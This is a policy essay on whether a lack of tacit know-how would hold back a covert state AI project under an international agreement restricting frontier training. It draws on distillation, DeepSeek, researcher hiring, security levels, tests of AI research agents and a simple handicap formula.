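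Later results suggest that the gap in hacking skill has not kept shrinking. An October 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in tests by CAISI and AISI but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin. AISI had warned that its own estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap did not predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. It also warned against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

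All these lags reflect differences in computing power as well as know-how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. If compute drives the frontier as strongly as the MIT study found, companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute should be behind even if they know everything the leaders know. In that case, the lag overstates the gap in know-how.

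Other things make the lag look shorter than it is. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so Epoch thinks their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. The leading companies also hold back some of their best models, which are therefore missing from the comparison.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Many developers train their models on text written by a stronger model. They send it thousands or millions of questions and use the answers as training data. People usually call this distillation, although the term strictly means training on the stronger model's probabilities for every possible next token, not only on its finished answers. A company can nearly match a rival's results this way without learning how the rival obtained them, so how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models is a poor guide to their developers' know-how.

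Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, needs relatively little text. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of the ability of its reasoning model R1 to smaller models, according to Epoch AI, while pre-training takes trillions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a hard maths competition, against R1's 79.8 percent. The method works less well for smaller models, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent.

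The leading American companies say that rivals have used their models' output on a large scale to train competing models. The Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden reports the accusations in *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' output to train a competitor. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By Epoch's rough calculation, MiniMax's share alone may have come to 100 billion tokens.

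These are claims by competitors, and the American companies also want their government to restrict Chinese rivals. The practice also occurs in the United States. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his own company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

Nobody knows exactly how much compute distillation saves. Epoch's author guesses that it cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. The saving can be far larger on narrow tests, which makes scores on those tests less trustworthy. He also thinks distillation alone probably cannot produce a strong reasoning model, because developers still have to run reinforcement learning at scale. That takes the engineering know-how that Marin and others found hard to get from public sources. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models on difficult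 hacking tasks.

### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters, is probably the best-known example of a developer outside the leading American laboratories that nearly caught up with them. In December 2024 it released V3, which was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Its R1 model came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, on at least some tests within months of o1's release.

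DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his researchers were mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities and included no special group of geniuses. He had an interest in presenting DeepSeek's success as home-grown, but other evidence makes it plausible that few of his staff came from the American frontier companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year, roughly half what OpenAI and Anthropic pay, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

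Despite its inexperienced staff, the company has invented and published several new methods. One reduces the memory a model needs while it is running. Another, called GRPO, simplifies reinforcement learning by comparing a group of the model's answers to the same question. Other developers can use these methods, so ideas flow both to and from the company. Epoch also notes that companies short of compute have more reason to try risky ways of saving it, because they lose less from a failed experiment than a company with much larger training runs would.

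The widely quoted claim that DeepSeek's R1 cost about $6 million is misleading. As Beck Reed Riden notes, the figure covers only marginal training compute. It leaves out salaries, chip purchases and earlier experiments, and experiments take most of the compute that AI companies buy. One Epoch researcher calls many claims about R1's cheapness overstated. His colleagues nevertheless estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, against perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though they regard the o1 figure as speculative. If both estimates are roughly right, DeepSeek came close to o1's performance with about a tenth of the compute.

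Epoch AI's data also suggest that DeepSeek's methods improved quickly. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the model scored 133 on the capability index. V3.2, a year later, took only about a quarter more calculations and scored 146. That 13-point gain is larger than the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and nearly all of it must have come from something other than training compute.

What DeepSeek borrowed is harder to establish. It knew from OpenAI's announcement that reasoning models worked, and that alone was valuable, just as knowing that an atomic bomb worked helped later bomb builders. If OpenAI's accusation is true, DeepSeek also had a steady supply of answers from the models it was trying to match. Researchers have compared the words that different models overuse, and one reading of the results is that DeepSeek trained first on text from OpenAI's models and then on text from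 Google's. Epoch AI is unsure what to make of this, partly because there are similar rumours that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's output.

DeepSeek is fairly good evidence that a team can do without veterans of the frontier companies. It is much weaker evidence about an isolated team, because DeepSeek's staff could read everything American companies published, talk to researchers elsewhere and ask the world's best models questions.

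### Copying a method once someone shows that it works

Several other companies also matched o1 within months by releasing their own reasoning models, some using several times less compute. An Epoch writer reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it, but Anthropic was already a frontier company with its own experienced staff.

In a better-documented case, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict the shapes of proteins in late 2020. A small team of academics knew some general facts about its design but not the details or the training methods. Within seven months they had built a program that scored 80 on the contest's main measure, against AlphaFold's 90, using about half the compute by Epoch's estimate. They were already experts in proteins, so the case is closer to the Soviet bomb programme than to Libya's, but it does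 show that a good team can reinvent most of a secret method in months when it knows that the method works.

Developers who copy others' methods still need to run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that they still have to find out what works, even with ideas from elsewhere. A company that learned a rival's whole method on the day of a release would also need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would move ahead in the meantime.

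### What hired researchers bring with them

In 2025 Meta tried to hire experienced people on a large scale. It already had plenty of computing power and years of practice at training large models, but it was reportedly discussing whether to abandon the largest version of its Llama 4 model. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how Meta spent heavily to lure leading researchers into a new superintelligence group under Alexandr Wang. Meta also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that an OpenAI co-founder had set up.

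Within about a year of the hiring, Meta was close to the frontier. The group's first model, Muse Spark, was released in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, scored 155.3, and the best model available scored 157.7.

This is what one would expect if know-how moves with people, but Meta also changed other things. It kept buying chips, had a year's worth of other companies' models and papers to study, and reorganised its AI work under new management. The combination of outside knowledge and new management resembles Iraq's case, where German engineers and a new manager arrived at about the same time. Muse Spark's success also doesn't show which recruits mattered. Several left quickly, some for OpenAI, so either they had already passed on what they knew or the project could do without them.

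Researchers often move between the leading companies. In July 2026 Google lost two of its best-known scientists, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Four founders of the start-up Thinking Machines left within a year. Axios describes the frontier companies as a tightly connected system hiring from the same small pool of people. In such a system, a company can keep a method to itself for long only if very few of its staff know it.

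The high salaries of experienced AI researchers are some evidence that they have something a company cannot read or download. But high pay might also reflect rare talent rather than knowledge, or a wish to keep someone away from a competitor. Some researchers expect the premium to shrink as AI systems take over more of their work, and are trying to earn as much as they can before it does.

Some know-how is also lost when staff change employers. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and long-standing teams, so a departure can interrupt a project even if the person leaving takes no secrets. Ouagrham-Gormley found that some knowledge of biological weapons was held only by a team as a whole. If the same is true of AI, a company that hires one member of a good team does not get all of the team's know-how.

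### A lawsuit over a job interview

xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI was about whether a new recruit had brought too much. By the end the case had narrowed to one event, according to Beck Reed Riden. xAI alleged that Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers, had revealed its methods for reinforcement learning and post-training on its model Grok 4 in a presentation to OpenAI's recruiters. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 and did not allow xAI to amend it again.

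The judge held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. She also held that a company does not legally "acquire" a secret merely by listening to what a candidate volunteers. She did not decide whether Li had revealed anything. The case ended before the two sides had to exchange evidence, so the public did not learn what the presentation contained or whether it was useful to OpenAI.

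Still, the allegation fits the view of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that people can pass on valuable methods in conversation. If xAI was right about the facts, the methods were explicit enough to put on slides, and a listener with enough skill might have used them. It would also be a leak of withheld knowledge rather than the teaching of a skill.

American law treats written and tacit knowledge differently. In California, where many AI companies are based, employers cannot enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. In 2020, a state court rejected a lawsuit against Apple, ruling that a company does nothing wrong by hiring someone who uses their own knowledge for its benefit, unless it also commits a separate wrongful act. Engineers who change jobs usually do not risk a lawsuit unless they copy files. The skills that are hardest to write down are therefore the ones staff can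 most easily take to a competitor, if they are free to leave.

In a suit filed against OpenAI in July 2026, Apple accuses recruiters of asking candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews. The suit concerns hardware, not model training, and the court has not ruled on Apple's claims. If the allegations are true, OpenAI wanted objects and drawings as well as people, even though more than 400 former Apple employees already worked there.

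### The value of inside information

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, by Buck and Anders, Buck guesses that the information from a job at a leading AI company would be as useful as being able to see 2.5 months into the future. This gives a rough estimate of how much such companies keep to themselves.

Of the kinds of inside information he considers, he thinks training methods have mattered least for making AI safe. A team that wanted to train a model would rank them much higher. The number is also only a guess, given without a margin of error.

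The post is more useful as evidence of how secrets leak. Companies limit what each employee can see, but Buck reckons that becoming a technical employee would close more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive. He often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, and some researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like important commercial secrets.

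Some training know-how did stay secret for a time. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew an important rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data before Google DeepMind published it. OpenAI kept the work that led to o1 secret for about ten months, and by one account it wrongly assumed that other companies already knew the method. Rivals followed within months of o1's release, which gave away much of what had mattered by showing them which line of work was worth pursuing.

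Buck and Anders expect insiders' advantage to shrink at first, as competition forces companies to release models soon after finishing them. They think it could then grow a great deal if one company uses its own AI systems to speed up its research and gets far enough ahead to stop releasing its best models. Two months of inside information would also matter more then, because the field would be moving faster.

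## What a walled-off AI team would lack

Suppose states agree to restrain frontier AI training, and one government carries on in secret. DeepSeek, Meta and the other developers that caught up with the leaders could read their rivals' papers, hire their staff and query their models. The government's walled-off team would lose much of that access.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit which fears that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, would have broken the ban. Nobody could keep more than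 the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. The treaty would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer, so a covert team would have to hide its researchers' work as well as its chips.

How much know-how the team lacked would depend heavily on which state ran it. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and either government could staff a secret project from its own companies. Any other state would have to look abroad for experts, as most weapons programmes did.

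| | Isolated weapons programme | Covert AI team, state with frontier laboratories | Covert AI team, state without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff at the start | Rarely any, though some trained abroad in civil work | Whole working groups | A few recruits, or citizens who worked abroad |
| Feedback from trials | Often slow; outsiders can detect a nuclear test | Days for small experiments; large runs need many chips | The same, with fewer people who can interpret the results |
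| Knowledge from outside | Published science, sometimes stolen or bought designs | Published methods, open-weight models and its own companies' private methods | Published methods and open-weight models |
| Copying the product | Each weapon needs its own material and manufacture | A computer can copy the finished model exactly | The same |

### Moving experienced people in

No country has begun its first bomb project with a team that had already built a bomb. Britain came closest, but its Los Alamos veterans turned out to have patchy practical knowledge. A government with frontier AI laboratories in its country could do better by moving whole groups, so that the people who choose the data, run the chips and judge the results keep working together. This would preserve know-how that no single member has. Yi Tay had trouble with rented chips after he left Google because he lacked this kind of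 shared know-how.

The recruits' knowledge would go out of date as the rest of the field moved on, but an effective agreement would slow the rest of the field too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level once it became a crime, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban. If he is roughly right, engineers who left a leading company on the day of the agreement might stay close to the best existing practice for years.

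A state without frontier laboratories would have a small pool to recruit from. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions more know the basics.

The size of the pool may matter less than these figures suggest, because a covert team would need only a few people from it. Marin trained its largest model with very few staff, although it could rent reliable chips and ask outsiders for advice. Judging by Carrigan's history of nuclear programmes, a state would probably look first to its own citizens who had worked abroad. But Pakistan's trouble with Khan's drawings suggests that one or two such people might not be enough.

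### Small trials and large ones

AI researchers can learn from their mistakes faster than weapons scientists, and with less risk of detection. Scher cites a study by Barnett (2025) of the new methods behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent, or with about 10²¹ calculations in total. Eight H100s at full speed could do that many calculations in about a day and a half. Scher knows of no technique that would reliably find every group of chips that small, though he did not study the question in depth. A bomb programme can wait years for enough plutonium to test a design.

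However, results from small experiments often don't hold for large models. Practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small tests fail at scale, as Hugging Face found with SmolLM3. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 study Scher also cites, found that the benefits of several of the most important recent methods differ between small and large runs. Testing those methods properly takes far more chips, which inspectors are more likely to find.

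Limits on chips would therefore make experience more valuable. A company with plenty of chips can try ten settings at full size and keep the best. A covert team might have enough chips for only one attempt, so it would need people who had seen large runs go wrong and could guess which settings were safe. A state with frontier laboratories would have such people, but another state might have to use scarce chips to learn what those people already know.

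Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of chips holds back AI research. If researchers can make most of their progress with small experiments, a covert team could reinvent a lot of the missing know-how without much risk of detection. If they need large experiments, the team would have trouble doing the research at all, and its lack of know-how would matter less than its lack of chips.

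### What still gets in

On the day the agreement began, a covert team would have every published paper, all the open code and every open-weight model. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by about four months. Centrifuge builders had a similar advantage once the American government published Zippe's reports.

What reached the team after that would depend on the agreement. Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on research, including having inspectors review papers before publication and limiting the spread of AI methods and data. If governments enforced these measures, little new knowledge would reach a covert team, though outsiders would also be producing less of it. If the agreement limited only chips and left research open, the team would get nearly everything outsiders discovered, except what they could not write down.

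An open-weight model is more useful than a paper because it already works. The nearest equivalent in the nuclear cases is the finished bomb that Gaddafi reportedly tried to buy from China and India. A team that downloads a model can run it at once and train it further, without the pre-training that gave Marin so much trouble. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's parameters can also reveal some of the methods behind it. But the team could not learn from the parameters alone how to build a much larger model.

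### One success is enough

A warhead factory needs skilled workers for every warhead it makes, and it can lose the skill when production stops, as happened with Fogbank. A trained AI model is a computer file, so once a team has succeeded, anyone with the file can run as many copies as their chips allow, without the skill that produced it. The team could also fail several times first, losing only time, money and the use of its chips.

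A lack of know-how would therefore not protect against theft. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, someone who steals a model's parameters can use the model immediately. Someone who steals a training method still has to train a model with it, but the method may be more valuable because it can improve every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had stolen it before publication could have made every model it trained more useful.

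A state without frontier laboratories might therefore gain more by stealing a model than by training one. Its lack of tacit knowledge would hinder it mainly when it tried to go beyond what it had stolen.

### The cost of keeping the secret

In the biological programmes, the secrecy that hid the work also kept staff from learning from one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how comparable secrecy would affect AI research, and set out five levels of security for training methods. Level 4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies, each roughly equivalent to 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million. Level 5 is meant to stop their top-priority operations, which may take 1,000 people several years and cost $1 billion.

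At level 4, staff could work remotely only from approved fixed places. They would have to report personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit their publications for review. They could not use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. Encryption would separate one group's work from another's, so that no employee could see all the methods. Level 5 would end remote work on protected methods and might require staff to live on site. Nobody could belong to two of the most sensitive groups at once.

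The RAND researchers think this last rule would particularly hamper AI research, which often requires combining ideas from several areas. Marin's engineers, for example, would probably have taken longer to trace the faults in their data if the clues had been split between separate groups.

The specialists RAND consulted disagreed about whether the highest levels of security were worth their cost, though both sides generally accepted that strong security would be expensive and that companies needed it. RAND does not estimate how much such security would slow the research.

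These levels describe how a company might protect its methods from thieves. A covert team would have the slightly different task of keeping its existence secret, but it would face the same main danger. The specialists worried most about people, including employees who let something slip in conversation. Any contact that taught the team something would also give an outsider a chance to notice the team.

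How freely staff could share knowledge would depend heavily on the project's size. A few dozen people in one building could talk openly and still keep outsiders away, much as scientists at Los Alamos did inside a closed town. This would be harder with thousands of staff at several sites, and managers would probably limit what each person knew. A state might accept weaker security to keep the research moving, but that would raise the risk of discovery.

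### Can AI systems carry the know-how?

A team that cannot hire experienced people might use AI systems instead. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

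OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, by which it meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still deciding what to work on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

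The companies are describing their own products, and experienced staff directed the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test that found a clearer limit. The team gave the central question of each of two unpublished research papers to an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks by itself. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on rented chips. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would for a leading conference.

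They rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and the only technical fault that people had to fix was in the software that ran the agents. The researchers surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

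The agents showed poor judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of tests too small to be conclusive. When AI reviewers pointed out serious faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A second test on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

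These weaknesses resemble the difference warhead designers described between running a computer program and knowing which of its results to trust. On this evidence, AI systems can already supply much of the practical engineering that newcomers to AI training lack, but much less of the judgment about what to try next and when to give up.

The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from two papers, and the graders had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also say nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Agents have already beaten human experts at some narrow tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up the training of a small model. If most of the gains come from tasks like that, a covert team could get further with agents than the two rejections suggest. The researchers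 plan to repeat the test with newer models.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that new scientific knowledge takes shape in conversation within closed groups of experts, and that only part of it is ever written down. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. They chose to ignore it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and partly because of its style. People learn this kind of judgment by belonging to a field. Collins thinks language models lack it because they learn mostly from written text. He and Thorne therefore expect models to be reliable on settled science and unreliable on questions that experts are still arguing about. Collins and Thorne don't claim that future systems could never overcome this.

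Collins and Thorne's argument is weaker for AI training than for physics, for two reasons. First, they count emails and text messages between colleagues who know one another as part of the conversation. AI companies keep many such messages, along with code and records of experiments, and could train a model on them. Second, they accept that machines can do useful research in fields where everyone agrees on the methods and progress means solving a series of set puzzles. Reducing a model's loss with a fixed amount of computing is close to that kind of puzzle, but deciding which new kind of model to build is not.

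*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, but it uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, not Collins's. Davies means rules that affect how a system behaves but that the system never states. A model could have a lot of tacit knowledge in that sense and still be unable to teach a team what the model's builders knew.

Relying on AI systems might also stop a team from learning. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) worry about AI results that people can check but do not understand well enough to teach or extend. Their paper is largely speculative, but they cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who had no help. A covert team could end up with a working model but little skill of its own, rather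 like Khan's customers.

A state with frontier laboratories could give its covert team the companies' best internal models. Other states would have to use open-weight or stolen models. Scher points out that anyone can copy an AI system and that inspectors would find it much harder to detect than a human researcher. His list therefore includes preventing the spread of models that can do AI research. If such models were already free to download when an agreement began, the agreement could not control much of the know-how.

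### A rough size for the handicap

Simple arithmetic can show how much a loss of contact might cost. Suppose that better methods multiply effective compute by g each year, and that a covert team still obtains a share f of this progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The share includes what the team reads, what leaks to it and what it works out for itself. After t years, outsiders' methods have improved by a factor of gᵗ and the team's by a factor of g^(ft). The team's handicap is the ratio between them:

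handicap = g^((1 − f)t)

A handicap of 3 means that the team needs three times as much training compute as outsiders to get the same result.

The RAND and MIT estimates of past progress both imply a g of about 3. The table also shows g = 6, in case AI systems speed up research.

| Share of progress obtained (f) | 2 years, g = 3 | 2 years, g = 6 | 5 years, g = 3 | 5 years, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
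| 0 | 9 | 36 | 243 | 7,776 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 16 | 88 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3 | 6 |

The handicap is easier to picture as a delay. The team's methods are (1 − f)t years behind, regardless of g. After two years, a team that obtains half of all progress is one year behind, and a team that obtains 80 percent is about five months behind.

Nobody knows f. DeepSeek's record suggests that a capable developer can keep up with most new methods, but DeepSeek was never walled off. f would also differ between states, since a team with experienced staff would reinvent more and make better use of whatever leaked.

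Tacit knowledge would account for only part of the handicap. The team would also lack knowledge that others keep secret, which spies might obtain, and discoveries that require more chips than it has. If tacit knowledge accounted for half of a handicap of 3 on a logarithmic scale, its share would be a factor of only about 1.7.

The formula also assumes that outsiders keep improving at their old pace. If an agreement cut g to 1.5, a team with f = 0.5 would have a handicap of only 1.5 after two years, because it would miss less outside progress.

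The shortage of chips would probably matter much more. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments slow AI development by agreement, includes a branch in which a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth of the chips used for that work. A MIRI staff member has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 chips might escape monitoring under MIRI's own proposal, which puts the scenario's figure at the top of that range.

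The scenario treats leaks of methods to a covert project as a real but uncertain danger. Largely for that reason, its lawful developers advance mainly by adding chips, not by finding better methods. A covert team can learn a method from a conversation, but it can't get chips that way.

### Keeping track of researchers

If only a few people hold the know-how, inspectors can watch them. A MIRI staff member's gut estimate was that if the 500 most important researchers stopped frontier work, progress in methods would fall to about a third of its present rate. But that estimate is for the whole field, and a covert team of 20 might need only a few of the 500, or none.

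Scher proposes interviewing researchers, which has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and rewarding whistleblowers. The American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects thanks to their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests placing permanent auditors in AI companies, as the United States has stationed inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. These measures would take away some of researchers' privacy, and Scher does not claim that all of them are ready or even desirable.

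Watching people would work best against a state that had to recruit from abroad. A company would notice when an engineer left, and friends might wonder where the engineer had gone. Detection would be harder if a government moved its own citizens into a secret project, since it would also control what inspectors could see. Scher suggests international search warrants. The chemical weapons treaty already lets members demand a short-notice inspection at any site in another member state, but no member has ever used this right.

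### What the handicap means for an agreement that inspectors cannot fully verify

Sceptics argue that an agreement nobody can verify is worthless, because a government that cheats will race ahead of those that comply. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) agree that an AI agreement would need ways to check compliance. They found that most of the proposed technical methods would take years to develop, though whistleblower programmes and interviews have long been used in other fields.

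A team with few chips and ageing methods would probably move slowly, whereas the sceptics assume that an undetected project could move quickly. Inspectors would therefore need to find the large projects, but could take longer to find the small ones, as long as they found them before those projects caught up. Dennis makes the same point about weapons, that a delay is valuable if other governments use the time. A missing skill also makes cheating less attractive, since the government takes the same risk of punishment for a smaller and later reward.

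But a covert team does not have to be fast if everyone else has stopped. Suppose the team had a two-hundredth of the old frontier's chips and could make up the difference only through better methods. If its methods improved threefold each year, it would catch up in a little under five years. At half that rate on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.7-fold a year, it would take nearly ten. These figures are only illustrative, but MIRI's proposal might need to last for decades. The team's weaker know-how would protect such an agreement for several years, and after that the agreement would depend on inspectors having found the project.

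The handicap would also be smallest for the two states whose compliance matters most. The United States and China could each start a covert project with experienced teams, private methods and AI systems that already do some of the research. An agreement between them could not rely much on a lack of tacit knowledge to hold back such a project, and would have to depend on finding hidden chips and on whistleblowers. Missing know-how could add years to a project already hampered by a lack of chips in a state with no frontier developers, weak institutions and few engineers, comparable to Libya in the nuclear case.
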